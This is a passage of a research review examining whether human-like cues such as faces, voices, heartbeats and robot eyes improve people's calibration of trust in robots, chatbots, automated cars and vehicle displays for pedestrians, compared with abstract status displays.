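| Camera-equipped machine with the same conversation | 68.9% |
| The same machine, giving its verdicts in a text box | 65.1% |

The difference between the most and least human-like robots was statistically significant but under three percentage points. This small effect seems to have come from the conversation, since adding a face and body made no further difference. People did not rate the humanoid as more intelligent than the text-box machine. All three robots scored around 4 out of 5, and people who rated their robot as more intelligent gave way to it more often.

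The larger problem was that people trusted a machine with no skill, whatever it looked like. A camera on a stand already seems a plausible source of answers about images. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that human likeness might matter more for social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions, where people could take a face as a sign of relevant abilities.

### The 2021 meta-analysis

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies of human-like robots and found that human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but no positive effect on task performance.

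The overall figure averages different kinds of outcome, so it does not measure how much trust rose. The performance result also does not prove that human-like robots never help people work better, because failing to find a benefit is weaker than finding evidence that there is none.

The estimated effects of giving software a face are small. Pak and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis in which Yee and colleagues pooled 25 studies and found that a face on an interface correlated .16 with people's subjective ratings and .09 with their performance (d of roughly 0.3 and 0.2). As in the robot analysis, the effect on performance was the weaker one. The two analyses covered different machines and outcomes, so the gap between them doesn't show that robots have a stronger effect than screens.

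Roesler and colleagues also found that the positive effects depended heavily on circumstances. One that plausibly matters is whether the feature is relevant to the task. Eyes that glance at where a robot's arm is about to reach help people nearby keep clear, but the same eyes would contribute little on a robot that only gives spoken directions. Relevance to the task isn't quite the same as carrying information about the machine's state, since a hand-shaped gripper might help a robot hold a cup without telling anyone anything. But for a status display the two largely coincide, because a display can help with a task only by telling the user something.

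The meta-analysis can't directly show whether human-like cues calibrate trust, because trust can rise whether or not the robots are reliable. A face that only raises trust helps people with a good robot and harms them with a poor one, so pooling studies of both could easily show no effect on performance.

### Chatbots: more human, but not always more trusted

Chatbots have human-like cues that most robots in these studies lacked, especially fluent conversation. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports two experiments with 3,500 people across ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and described what made it seem human or not. They mostly talked about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned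 consciousness, morality or a soul.

The second experiment built on these answers and was the only one that measured trust. It involved 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Some talked to a plain chatbot with a robot emoji. Others talked to one that had a human emoji and a name, such as Alex, wrote informally and varied the speed of its replies. Separately, the researchers made the chatbot's manner either factual or warm. The warm version asked follow-up questions and adapted its style to the user's.

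The version with all the human-like features seemed more human, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and people sent it more messages (d = 0.25). But in the trust game they entrusted it with almost exactly as much as the plainest version (d = 0.002), and a further test showed that any average difference was probably smaller than d = 0.2. This may be because the features didn't change how intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was.

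The averages may hide opposite reactions in different countries. Brazilians reported more trust in AI after talking to a human-like version, while Japanese participants reported less after talking to the version with a name and an informal style but no added warmth. The researchers rightly call these comparisons exploratory. Only about 100 people per country saw each version. Six countries, three human-like versions and six outcomes also made for 108 comparisons with the plain chatbot, and about five would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere.

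The conversations lasted around four minutes and covered everyday subjects such as food. This is a realistic use of a chatbot, but participants had little to be right or wrong about and received no advice with consequences. The results don't show whether a friendly Alex would persuade someone to skip a second opinion.

Advice about savings is closer to that situation. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, mostly in the United States, consult a simulated AI financial adviser. The adviser had a human photograph or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a warm or machine-like communication style. The study tested all eight combinations. Communication style had the clearest effect on how human the adviser seemed, while the photograph had a smaller effect and the name had practically none.

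None of the cues, alone or in combination, produced a significant difference in trust. Yet people who found the adviser more human also trusted it more, with a correlation of .39 for trust in its competence and .59 for trust based on warmth. Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues act on trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem human.

That may be right, but the correlation isn't strong evidence for it. The researchers assigned the cues at random, but they could not randomly assign how human the adviser seemed to people. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might rate the adviser as human, warm and competent for that reason alone.

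Still, the lack of an effect on trust doesn't refute the indirect route, because any such effect would have been very small. The most human-like adviser seemed only 0.35 standard deviations more human than the most machine-like one. Even if the correlations were entirely causal, that difference would raise trust in the adviser's competence by about 0.14 standard deviations and warmth-based trust by about 0.21. With around 157 people in each of the eight groups, a comparison of the two extremes would usually miss effects of that size.

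Some human-like cues don't even make a machine seem more human. In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an automated aid for judging whether a hypothetical nuclear reactor was in danger. Simple human-like features did not make the aid seem more human or improve trust in it. The humanoid picture in the periscope experiment did not improve calibration.

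Age also matters, but not consistently. The doctor's photograph raised stated trust among students but not among older adults. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, however, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 1,530 Americans a simulated language model that either spoke or only wrote, and that called itself either "I" or "the system". The youngest group anthropomorphised it least. Perhaps people who grew up with talking software are less impressed by a voice, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

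### Are decorative cues deceptive?

Anna's photograph looks like a trick if it makes the pharmacist trust the software more without making the software any better. Leong and Selinger made a similar complaint in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) about what they called "dishonest anthropomorphism", design that exploits people's habits of reading human features. The standard example is a home robot that turns its eyes away, so that people feel unobserved, while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording.

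In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher distinguishes between robots that give a false signal about the outside world, robots that appear to have a state or ability they lack, and robots that conceal one they have. He regards concealment, such as a hidden camera, as the serious wrong, and doubts that the mere appearance of an inner state should count as deception.

Anna's photograph conceals nothing, so whether it deceives depends largely on what the pharmacist comes to believe. If the white coat suggests that a qualified person reviews the readings, that belief is false and the designer is responsible for it. But the pharmacist may know that Anna is software and still check fewer prescriptions. In that case the pharmacist holds no false belief, and "manipulation" would be a better word than "deception". A label saying that Anna is a computer program would correct the false belief but might do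 little about the habit of checking less. The people in the ten-country experiments knew that they were talking to an AI, and the human-like version still seemed more human to them.

The evidence only partly supports each of three defences of human-like design: that its effect on trust is small, that the effect varies between cultures, and that it soon wears off.

The effect was small in the drone simulation and undetectable in the trust game. The 2021 meta-analysis found a medium-sized overall effect, although this was not an effect on trust alone. Holbrook and colleagues point out that even a small effect can matter when many people make serious decisions. In their experiment, participants changed about 28 more answers per thousand disagreements with the humanoid than with the text-box machine. Because the advice was random, none of those extra changes was justified.

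Variation between cultures is a reason not to ban friendly chatbots worldwide, as *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* argues. But it doesn't show that the cues are harmless. If the Brazilian result holds up, a design that has no effect on average could still cause overtrust in a country of over 200 million people, and a company could choose its cues for each market separately.

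The claim that the effect wears off has the least direct support. People may plausibly stop caring about a face once they have seen the machine make mistakes, and the behaviour that Kulms and Kopp observed fits this. But the students who saw the doctor's photograph gave the app higher trust ratings on average over 30 questions, even though they learned the correct answer after each one. *Almost Human* (de Visser and colleagues, 2016) also provides evidence that people's trust in human-like agents holds up better as the agents' advice gets worse. And people make some decisions, such as whether to give an AI agent access to their inbox, before they have any experience to learn from.

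In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue that research on human-like language models has focused too much on risks such as overtrust and given designers too little guidance. They say designers should adjust how human-like a system is to match what it can do. A very capable assistant could have a rich personality, and a limited one should look and sound like a limited machine.

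This advice is sensible and would rule out the worst cases, such as a confident doctor's face on a poor diagnostic app. But it depends on people's trust changing predictably with the setting, which mostly didn't happen in the chatbot experiments. It also addresses only the overall level of trust, since the pharmacist would see the same well-chosen face beside both right and wrong readings.

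## Faces, heartbeats and voices that show how sure a machine is

In four experiments, researchers tested displays that change with the machine's state: a shrugging face, a robot's confidence indicator, a heartbeat and a tone of voice. People generally handled the machine better with the display. It is less clear whether the human form helped or whether any display with the same information would have done as well.

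### A shrugging face in a car

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, put drivers in a simulated car that drove itself most of the time. The drivers worked on other tasks but had to cooperate with the automation to stay safe. In unclear situations, some of them saw a symbol on the instrument panel, while the others had no such symbol. Everyone drove with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. *Feeling Uncertain* (2020), a later driving study, describes the symbol as a confused face reaching out with open palms. It appears to be the shrugging cartoon character that Carter and colleagues mention.

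The main measure was time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit something if it kept the same speed and direction. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision than those without it. They also seemed more aware of the traffic and knew more about how fallible the automation was. Even so, they rated their trust in it higher.

The higher trust here seems earned, unlike the kind that critics of human-like design worry about, because the two groups' cars were not equally good. A car that shows when it is unsure deserves more trust than one that fails without notice, even if both fail equally often, because its driver can look away with less risk. Similarly, in the online navigation experiment *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, operators made better-informed choices about how much autonomy to give a robot when it reported how proficient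 it expected to be. They also performed better and trusted the robot more.

The drivers' higher trust may have been justified, or they may just have liked the face. Beller and colleagues could not tell which, because only the drivers who saw the face got the information.

Time to collision during a failure also measures only what happens when relying on the car is a mistake, much like the false-alarm rate. Drivers could gain those extra seconds by watching the road constantly, but then the automation would be of little use to them. A full test of calibration would also check whether they left the car alone when it was working properly.

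### A robot's confidence indicator

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied a remotely operated robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run. Operators had to keep it on the right path, avoid obstacles and finish quickly while doing secondary tasks, and they could shift control between themselves and the robot. Their pay depended on how well they did. Sixteen operators had an indicator of the robot's confidence and 12 had no information about it.

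According to Yanco in *Designing Robots for Humans*, operators with the indicator were better at dividing control between themselves and the robot than those without it, but their trust was no different. They also had a higher workload and switched modes more often.

People can change what they do with a robot without changing how much they trust it, possibly because trust changes slowly. Desai and colleagues measured trust during the run as well as afterwards, and found that it had inertia. An operator can take control as soon as the robot's confidence drops, and hand it back a minute later, without forming a new opinion of the robot. In that case, a trust rating would miss most of the benefit of a good status display.

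The operators with the indicator were 22 years old on average and those without it were 37, so age could explain some of the difference in how they handled the robot. The trust result may depend on the set-up, since the wider research project's summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, includes the finding that status feedback can improve trust.

The indicator came in two versions, "semantic" and "non-semantic", with eight operators each. Yanco does not describe the semantic version as a face and reports the results for both versions together. The experiment is therefore evidence that showing a robot's confidence can help, but not evidence about human-like cues.

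Yanco concludes from it that operators should get feedback only when the robot is failing. That should reduce the workload. It would also suit a human-like display, because operators would not see a friendly face when nothing was wrong. Beller's shrugging face came close to this, but the heartbeat in the next experiment ran continuously.

### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze and colleagues gave the heartbeat display to half of their 34 drivers. All 34 rode for 20 minutes along a simulated British motorway at 70 miles an hour while searching for targets on a tablet. The fog varied between four levels, and the heartbeat changed with it, to 50, 80, 110 or 140 beats a minute. A number next to the animation showed the rate, and the screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up.

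In the thickest fog, the car met a stopped vehicle it could not handle. Seven seconds before impact, it signalled the driver to take over, while another vehicle was passing on the right. This was the only failure in the test drive. About midway through the drive, the researchers had frozen the simulation in a similar situation, blanked the screens and asked the drivers what was going on around them.

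| | No heartbeat | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the driving situation answered correctly | 49% | 68% |
| Minimum time to collision during the takeover | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first reacted | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
| Perceived effort (7-point scale) | 3.71 | 5.53 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in reaction time. The drivers with the heartbeat probably did better because they already knew where the other vehicles were so could steer more smoothly.

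During the drive, an experimenter repeatedly asked drivers how much, as a percentage, they currently trusted the car to drive safely. Among drivers with the heartbeat display, trust fell by about 16 percentage points for each step down in visibility. Among the others, it hardly changed. They could see the same fog if they looked up, but apparently did not connect it with the car's sensors.

The ratings may be weak evidence. The researchers had explained the display, so a driver who saw "140" on the panel might have given a low percentage just because it was the expected answer. The eye-tracking data are more convincing. When thick fog followed a clear stretch, drivers with the heartbeat display shifted about 22% of their viewing time to the road, and their attention to the tablet fell by about the same amount. The other drivers' attention did not change significantly.

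The heartbeat did not raise trust in clear conditions, although Kunze and colleagues note that earlier research on human-like features and the higher ratings for Beller's symbol gave reason to expect it would. They suggest that a feature raises trust only if people easily recognise it as human, as they do a face. Drivers may also have treated the heartbeat as a gauge, but this can't be checked because the researchers did not ask whether it made the car seem human. The drivers' own heart rates did not rise with the display, and they reported no more frustration than the others, so there is little sign that the display made them anxious.

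However, drivers spent about 12% of their viewing time on the display before the takeover, and they disliked having to keep checking it. They also completed fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear conditions, when they had the least reason to worry. Part of the heartbeat's effect was therefore general caution, which would be a drawback for a designer who wanted people to enjoy the benefits of a self-driving car.

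The study also didn't test what happens when the heartbeat is misleading. For example, drivers might learn to ignore a racing heart after many trouble-free trips through thick fog. This could not show up in the results because there was only one failure, and it came when the heart rate was at its highest.

### SAM's voice and the expectation model

Carter and colleagues call the model behind their periscope experiment the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, or HATEM. It describes a loop in which a user predicts whether the machine's next piece of advice will be right, based on some understanding of how the machine performs in different conditions, and then compares the prediction with what happens. A correct prediction raises the user's confidence in future predictions and an incorrect one lowers it, but both improve the user's understanding.

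In HATEM, trust is this confidence. People can therefore have well-calibrated trust in a machine that fails often if they can tell when it will fail, while their trust in one that fails rarely but unpredictably is brittle and drops sharply after a surprise. The model also includes the bold claim that everything else known to affect trust, including reliability and appearance, does so solely by helping people predict errors.

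Trust in HATEM's sense is closer to what other researchers call calibration than to trust in Lee and See's sense. Someone who has learned that SAM is always wrong in fog can predict its errors there perfectly, and so "trusts" it in HATEM's terms, though most people would say that this person doesn't trust SAM in fog. HATEM's prediction that useful information about errors improves trust is therefore true almost by definition. Its prediction that human-like features have no effect without such information is more substantial.

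The experiment tested this with 98 students, of whom the researchers analysed 93. Each judged 96 ships and got feedback after every answer.

| SAM's voice | Trust questionnaire | Confidence in accepted advice (7-point scale) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 4.55 | 4.99 | 2.06 |
| Random inflection | 4.90 | 4.97 | 2.16 |
| Informative inflection | 5.39 | 5.79 | 4.54 |

A d' of 4.54 is extremely high. If people had no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, they would accept about 99% of SAM's right answers and 1% of its wrong ones. With a d' of 2.06, they would accept about 85% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, or about seven of the 48 wrong answers. Carter and colleagues don't report bias (c), so the actual rates may have been less symmetrical.

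The comparison between the random and informative voices is the best evidence in the four experiments. People rated the two voices about equally human-like, so the large gap in d' must come from the information and not from how human SAM sounded. But the trust questionnaire gave almost no evidence of a difference between these two groups, with a Bayes factor of 1.2, where 1 means the data favour neither side.

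People who saw SAM pictured as a humanoid robot had a d' of 3.06 and those who saw it pictured as a camera lens had 2.87, which Carter and colleagues treat as evidence of no difference. But participants who saw the humanoid did not rate SAM as more human-like than those who saw the lens did. Only in a follow-up survey, in which 17 people saw both pictures, was the humanoid rated as clearly more human. The main experiment therefore shows that this picture made no difference, but it is weaker evidence about human appearance in general.

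SAM's errors were also more predictable than they first seem. SAM was right on 32 of the 48 nearby ships. These included all 16 in clear weather and none in fog, so the other 16 must have been the ones in haze. By the same arithmetic, it was wrong on every distant ship in haze. A simple rule would therefore have sorted all 96 answers correctly: accept SAM's advice in clear weather and on nearby ships in haze, and reject the rest. The researchers had told everyone that SAM struggled in haze and more so in fog, especially at long range.

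Few people who heard the monotone or random voice can have used this rule. Someone who accepted everything in clear weather, nothing in fog and a random half in haze would have a d' of 1.93, close to what those two groups achieved. In principle, people could have worked out everything the informative voice conveyed from the picture in front of them. The voice saved them that work, which is a good reason to have a status display, though a slightly different reason from supplying information they lacked.

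This bears on another of HATEM's predictions, that people improve with practice only if they have useful information. The table below compares the first and last 16 images. Its figures are lower than the overall ones, probably because the calculation limits near-perfect scores more severely with so few images. The two sets are therefore not directly comparable.

| SAM's voice | d' on the first 16 images | d' on the last 16 images |
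|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 1.63 | 2.13 |
| Random inflection | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| Informative inflection | 3.16 | 3.85 |

Carter and colleagues tested each group separately and found strong evidence of improvement only with the informative voice. But the monotone group gained 0.50, not far short of the informative group's 0.69, and the researchers' combined analysis favoured a model in which all the groups improved at the same rate. The informative voice clearly helped from the start, though it is much less certain whether its advantage grew with experience.

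Two other features of the design probably made the informative voice look better than a similar voice would in a real product. One is that its pitch was never misleading. The pharmacy's strong face is a more realistic target, and someone who followed only a cue that good would have a d' of 2.12, about the same as the monotone group achieved without any cue. People would do better by combining the cue with their own judgement, but they would not gain as much as they did in the experiment.

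The researchers also trained people to use the informative voice. They explained that SAM would express certainty and uncertainty, and had participants practise until they could tell three rising inflections from three falling ones. The other groups got no such training. The experiment therefore did not test the usual argument for a human tone of voice, which is that people understand it without instruction.

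### Human form and information

The table shows which combinations of form and information the three experiments with human-like cues covered.

| | No information about the machine's state | Information about the machine's state |
|---|---|---|
| Plain form | Monotone SAM; cars without a display | |
| Human-like form | SAM with random inflection | SAM with informative inflection; cars with the shrugging face or the heartbeat |

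Both car experiments compared a human-like, informative display with no display, so either property could explain the benefit. Carter and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of these properties, leaving out information without human form. They found that human form alone had no measurable benefit and that adding information to it helped a lot, but they could not tell whether the information needed the human form.

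SAM could have filled the empty cell by keeping its monotone voice and playing a short beep before any part of its advice that was likely to be wrong. HATEM predicts that this would have worked just as well if people could understand the beep as easily. Carter and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the shrugging cartoon character, attributing its benefit to the information it conveyed rather than its human-like appearance. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the opposite one, that the shrug worked because drivers understood it at a glance and would have overlooked a plain light.

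The heartbeat is an even less pure test of human-like cues, because the display also used a number and red flashes, which are not human-like. A driver could have ignored the animated heart and learned exactly as much from the number beside it, or looked up at the road whenever the panel flashed red. Showing the heartbeat alone would have tested human form better, though it would probably have made a worse display.

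### Bars, belts and lights

Displays with no human features can have similar effects. In a driving study by Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), summarised by Kunze and colleagues, seven bars showed the car's confidence, filling up like the signal strength on a mobile phone. Drivers with the bars spent more time looking away from the road than drivers without them, yet took over faster when they had to. This is close to ideal, since they relied on the car more while it could handle the driving and still responded better when it couldn't.

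The heartbeat, by contrast, made drivers do less of their other task and did not significantly speed up their reactions. The simulators, tasks and failures were different, so we can't tell from this comparison whether bars work better than a heartbeat. It does suggest that a car can show its confidence usefully without imitating a person.

*Feeling Uncertain* tested a belt with 16 small motors that vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching, and more strongly as the time to collision shrank. When the sensors could not determine which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions. In a foggy tunnel, neither the driver nor the sensors could locate vehicles more than about 33 metres away. Without the sweeping signal, the belt did not vibrate until a vehicle came within that range.

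The 14 drivers generally recognised when the system was uncertain. In the tunnel, they rated the belt more useful and more satisfying with the sweeping signal than without it. Their ratings with the signal were not significantly different from those they gave on a foggy road where the sensors worked perfectly. Some of the appeal may have come from the earlier warning, since the alternative to this vague signal was no signal at all, but that is a realistic choice for designers.

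Abstract displays can also raise trust. In *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023), 34 people rode in a virtual-reality car that conveyed its confidence by sight, sound or vibration. Sound and vibration both increased trust and perceived safety compared with no confidence display. Vibration is not a human-like cue, so the higher trust ratings for Beller's symbol may have had nothing to do with its face.

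An abstract display may affect trust even when it is uninformative. Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, placed a strip of lights above a tablet on which 20 people were doing a memory task. The strip ranged from red for low reliability to green for high. During the main parts of the drive, the car handled 70% of overtaking situations correctly whatever the colour. Most participants noticed no difference in the car's performance, but they said they trusted it more when the strip was in the "reddish range", which was supposed to indicate lower reliability.

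Perhaps they took the red light as a sign of honesty, or felt safer because it kept them alert. The finding is based on what 20 people said afterwards, so it is limited evidence. Still, it suggests that faces and voices may not be the only cues with side effects. People may also respond to a coloured bar that is only decorative.

An uncertainty display can also make people less watchful. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, studied drivers who were busy with another activity on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road. An uncertainty display alone made their monitoring worse, and it helped only when the other activity was also interrupted. Perhaps drivers who have a display to rely on feel less need to look at the road. Looking less would be sensible only if the display reliably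 showed when they needed to look, and dangerous otherwise.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments clearly isolates the effect of presenting the same information in a human-like rather than an abstract form. Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), came closest. It followed up the heartbeat with a display that drivers could notice out of the corner of their eye, with vibration added at the highest level of uncertainty. This display needed fewer glances and less effort than the earlier human-like one. *Feeling Uncertain* reports that drivers also distributed their attention more appropriately and took over the driving better.

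The abstract display did better mostly because it was in a different place and partly used a different sense, which has little to do with human likeness. A heartbeat that drivers could feel through the seat might have done just as well. The result does show that any advantage the heartbeat had from being human-like was too small to make up for drivers having to look down at the instrument panel.

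The two versions of the robot's confidence indicator might have provided the missing comparison if the semantic one was a face. But with eight operators per version, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference, of around 1.5 standard deviations.

More recent research on cars has not filled the gap. Jansen, Colley and colleagues, for example, had 50 people watch driving videos over three days, with graphics that showed how uncertain the car was about pedestrians and other vehicles. Three days is better than a single session, since people may get used to a display or tire of it. But the study does not show whether a face would work better than these graphics.

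The pharmacy could easily run the missing experiment. The prescription reader estimates its own chance of error. One group of pharmacists sees the estimate as a face that looks more puzzled as the chance of error rises. A second group sees it as an amber bar of the same size, in the same place and at the same moments. A third group sees a face that changes at random, a fourth sees a bar that changes at random, and a fifth sees neither a face nor a bar. Nobody gets special training. The researchers count how often each group accepts correct readings and how often it accepts wrong ones.

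If information is all that matters, the informative face and the informative bar should produce the same d'. If people understand a puzzled look more readily than a bar, the face should produce a higher d', at least at first. If a face raises trust just by being a face, c should be lower with each face than with the matching bar, whether the display is informative or random. More than one of these could be true, so the experiment needs the random displays and both measures.

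The existing evidence suggests that a good bar would provide most of the benefits of a good face. The clearest benefits so far have come when displays gave people information, and several abstract displays have also shown benefits. This is only a guess, and small experiments will not settle it. Researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the face and the bar, whereas Kunze and colleagues had 17.

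## Whether people understand what the signals mean

The puzzled face on the prescription reader can help only if the pharmacist notices it, understands that the machine may have misread the prescription, and checks the paper. Suppose pharmacists notice the face 80% of the time, understand it 80% of the times they notice it, and check the paper 80% of the times they understand it. The face will then lead to a check only 51% of the times it appears (.80 × .80 × .80). In the earlier example, the strong face appeared on 16 of the 20 wrong readings in every hundred. At that rate, it would lead the pharmacist to catch only about eight of them.

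Researchers can test noticing with eye-tracking glasses, which record where people look and when. They can also show a wrong signal a few times and ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything odd. To test decoding, they show people the signal without an explanation and ask what it means, preferably without a list of answers. To test action, they put people in a situation where the signal matters and record what they do. This test should include occasions when the right response is to do nothing.

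### Robot eyes and arrows

Eyes should be good at directing attention, because people tend to look automatically where others are looking. Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023), in *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI*, gave 39 people a screen-based task with human eyes, two designs of robot eyes or a pair of arrows. Participants found all the eyes easy to read, and all the eyes directed their attention.

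Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, tested the idea with 42 people and a real robot, Sawyer. The robot reached towards one of six coloured squares, and participants had to tap the same colour on a tablet as soon as they could tell where the arm was going. Sawyer's screen showed eyes, arrows or nothing. The eyes and arrows turned to the target a second before the arm moved, except on two occasions when they pointed to the wrong square. The researchers didn't explain the eyes or arrows to participants because they expected people to use them automatically.

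Most people did not understand what the signals meant. Of the 28 participants who saw eyes or arrows, 20 said they never used them or used them only sometimes, and only 9 noticed the misleading ones. People who saw the eyes still looked at the right square about 0.4 seconds sooner than people who saw a blank screen, but they weren't significantly faster at choosing it. Some participants couldn't tell whether the eyes pointed at the front or back row of squares, so they may have waited for the arm to confirm the target.

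In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) ran an improved version twice, with 42 people each time. They first told participants what the eyes or arrows meant and demonstrated them. They exaggerated the difference between near and far targets, and kept the eyes and arrows fixed on the target while the arm reached for it.

| | Not explained (2025) | Explained, first experiment (2026) | Explained, second experiment (2026) |
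|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the right square: eyes | 2.87 s | 2.51 s | 2.48 s |
| First look at the right square: arrows | 3.01 s | 2.93 s | 2.59 s |
| First look at the right square: blank screen | 3.30 s | 3.27 s | 3.04 s |
| Time to choose it: eyes | 3.92 s | 3.71 s | 3.58 s |
| Time to choose it: arrows | 3.95 s | 4.08 s | 3.80 s |
| Time to choose it: blank screen | 4.18 s | 4.36 s | 4.15 s |
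| People who noticed the misleading eyes or arrows | 9 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

The choice times for 2025 come from only the last 12 movements. In the 2026 experiments, people who saw the eyes chose the right square about 0.6 seconds sooner than people who saw a blank screen, and most people noticed when the eyes or arrows were wrong. The explanation probably helped a lot, but the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much.

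These experiments also come close to the comparison missing from research on confidence displays, since the eyes and arrows carried the same information in the same place. People chose faster with the eyes than with the arrows, by 0.37 seconds in one experiment and 0.21 in the other, but neither difference was significant. In an exploratory analysis of both experiments combined, the eyes had a modest advantage before the misleading trials (p = .044). In the first experiment, people who saw the eyes were also less accurate (88% against 95%), so they may have been guessing earlier.

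If the eyes' advantage is real, it doesn't seem to come from making the robot more human. People rated Sawyer's appearance below 20 out of 100 for human likeness with or without eyes. Eyes also might be no better than a bar at showing doubt, because they can point at a square but a machine's doubt has no location.

### Eyes, faces and words on cars

Pedestrians can't exchange glances with a driver when a car drives itself, so researchers have worked extensively on displays for the outside of vehicles. Tran et al. (2026) analysed 620 studies from 2014 to 2025 and note that companies already use such displays on real roads.

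In an experiment described in the University of Tokyo's *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (2022), Chia-Ming Chang, Takeo Igarashi and colleagues fitted a golf cart with two large robotic eyes. The eyes turned towards the pedestrian when the cart was going to stop and away when it wasn't. Eighteen people watched recordings in virtual reality and had three seconds each time to decide whether to cross. When the cart had eyes, men made fewer dangerous crossings and women waited needlessly less often.

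The researchers counted both kinds of mistake, so this is better evidence of calibration than a higher trust rating would be. But the experiment included only nine men and nine women, and the researchers had not expected the sexes to differ, so that difference may not hold up. The comparison was with a cart that gave no signal, so the experiment can't show whether eyes work better than words or lights.

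Another problem is that eyes suggest the car has noticed someone, but the pedestrian needs to know whether it will stop. Human drivers often look at a pedestrian and keep going. In the experiment, the eyes turned towards the pedestrian only when the cart was going to stop, which made them more informative than a driver's glance.

Words are less ambiguous than smiles or moving lights. In virtual reality, pedestrians have generally understood the word WALK on the front of a car the first time they saw it, but needed several encounters to learn what a smile or a moving light meant. Once they had learned, the displays made them feel about equally safe. A face that stops smiling is particularly hard to interpret because it could show what the car is about to do or warn the pedestrian.

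Text has its own drawbacks. Not everyone can read the language, and the letters may be too small to read from far away. An instruction to walk could also be bad advice if there is other traffic. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the UK's Highway Code tells drivers not to wave, flash their lights or use the horn to invite pedestrians across. A sign such as "STOPPING" gives no instruction, but people may find a direct instruction easier to understand.

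Large and colleagues tested three displays on real roads: a human face, a car motif, and an abstract design that only hinted at human features. They hid the driver inside a seat costume so that the car appeared to be driving itself, then filmed pedestrians and collected 64 survey responses. The face attracted more and longer glances than the other displays. But people rated both the face and the car motif well for clarity and trust, and rated the abstract design worst, so a picture's familiarity may matter more than whether it looks human.

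These were opinions about clarity, though, and the displays differed in other ways, including how they were fitted to the car. Many pedestrians also said they still relied on the car's movements when deciding to cross. In a thesis on external vehicle displays, Eisele found that the surrounding traffic situation also significantly affects how well pedestrians understand them.

### Do people need to learn the signal?

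Designers often favour human-like signals because people already seem to know how to read them. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026) tests a plain light and shows how much difference learning can make. The eHMI, or external human-machine interface, is a strip of light along the bottom of a car's windscreen. When the car is stopping for someone, part of the strip brightens and shifts according to where that person is standing.

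Thirty people encountered the car in virtual reality and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Half had first watched a three-minute video about the light. They pressed the button 1.35 seconds sooner when the car had the light than when it didn't, compared with 0.48 seconds sooner for those who hadn't seen the video. The video group also felt safer with the light from the first encounter, while the others took time to get used to it but eventually felt as safe.

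The evidence doesn't suggest that human-like signals avoid this problem. Pedestrians had to learn what a smile on a car meant, most people ignored Sawyer's eyes when nobody explained them, and Carter and colleagues trained people to use SAM's informative voice. The claim that no learning is necessary seems true mainly of where people look. A machine's eyes can direct someone's gaze without training, but people may still need to learn that the eyes predict what the machine will do.

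How much this matters depends on how often people see the signal. A pharmacist who sees the puzzled face dozens of times a day could learn what it means in a morning. A pedestrian might see a particular make of driverless car only once a month, and if every company chooses its own signal, learning one may not help with understanding another.

### Crossing too soon

*Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* warns that crossing sooner isn't necessarily safer. The experiment included cars that didn't stop, but the published analysis covers only those that did, so it gives no false-alarm rate. People may have understood the light or become more willing to step out in front of any car that had one.

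Marcus et al. (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, found that external displays helped pedestrians understand what fully automated vehicles were going to do and also raised perceived safety and trust. The extra trust is justified only if the vehicles reliably do what their displays indicate.

Pedestrians may watch the display instead of the car. Normally they can see a car slowing down, which is direct evidence that it will stop. If a display comes on before the car brakes, they have only the display to go on, and in virtual reality some people have felt safe to cross at that point. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres in 1.35 seconds. Relying on the display saves a pedestrian a little time when it is right, but leaves less time to notice that the car isn't slowing when it is wrong.

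A designer could reduce this risk by turning the display on only after braking has begun. But the display would then add less to what pedestrians can already see.

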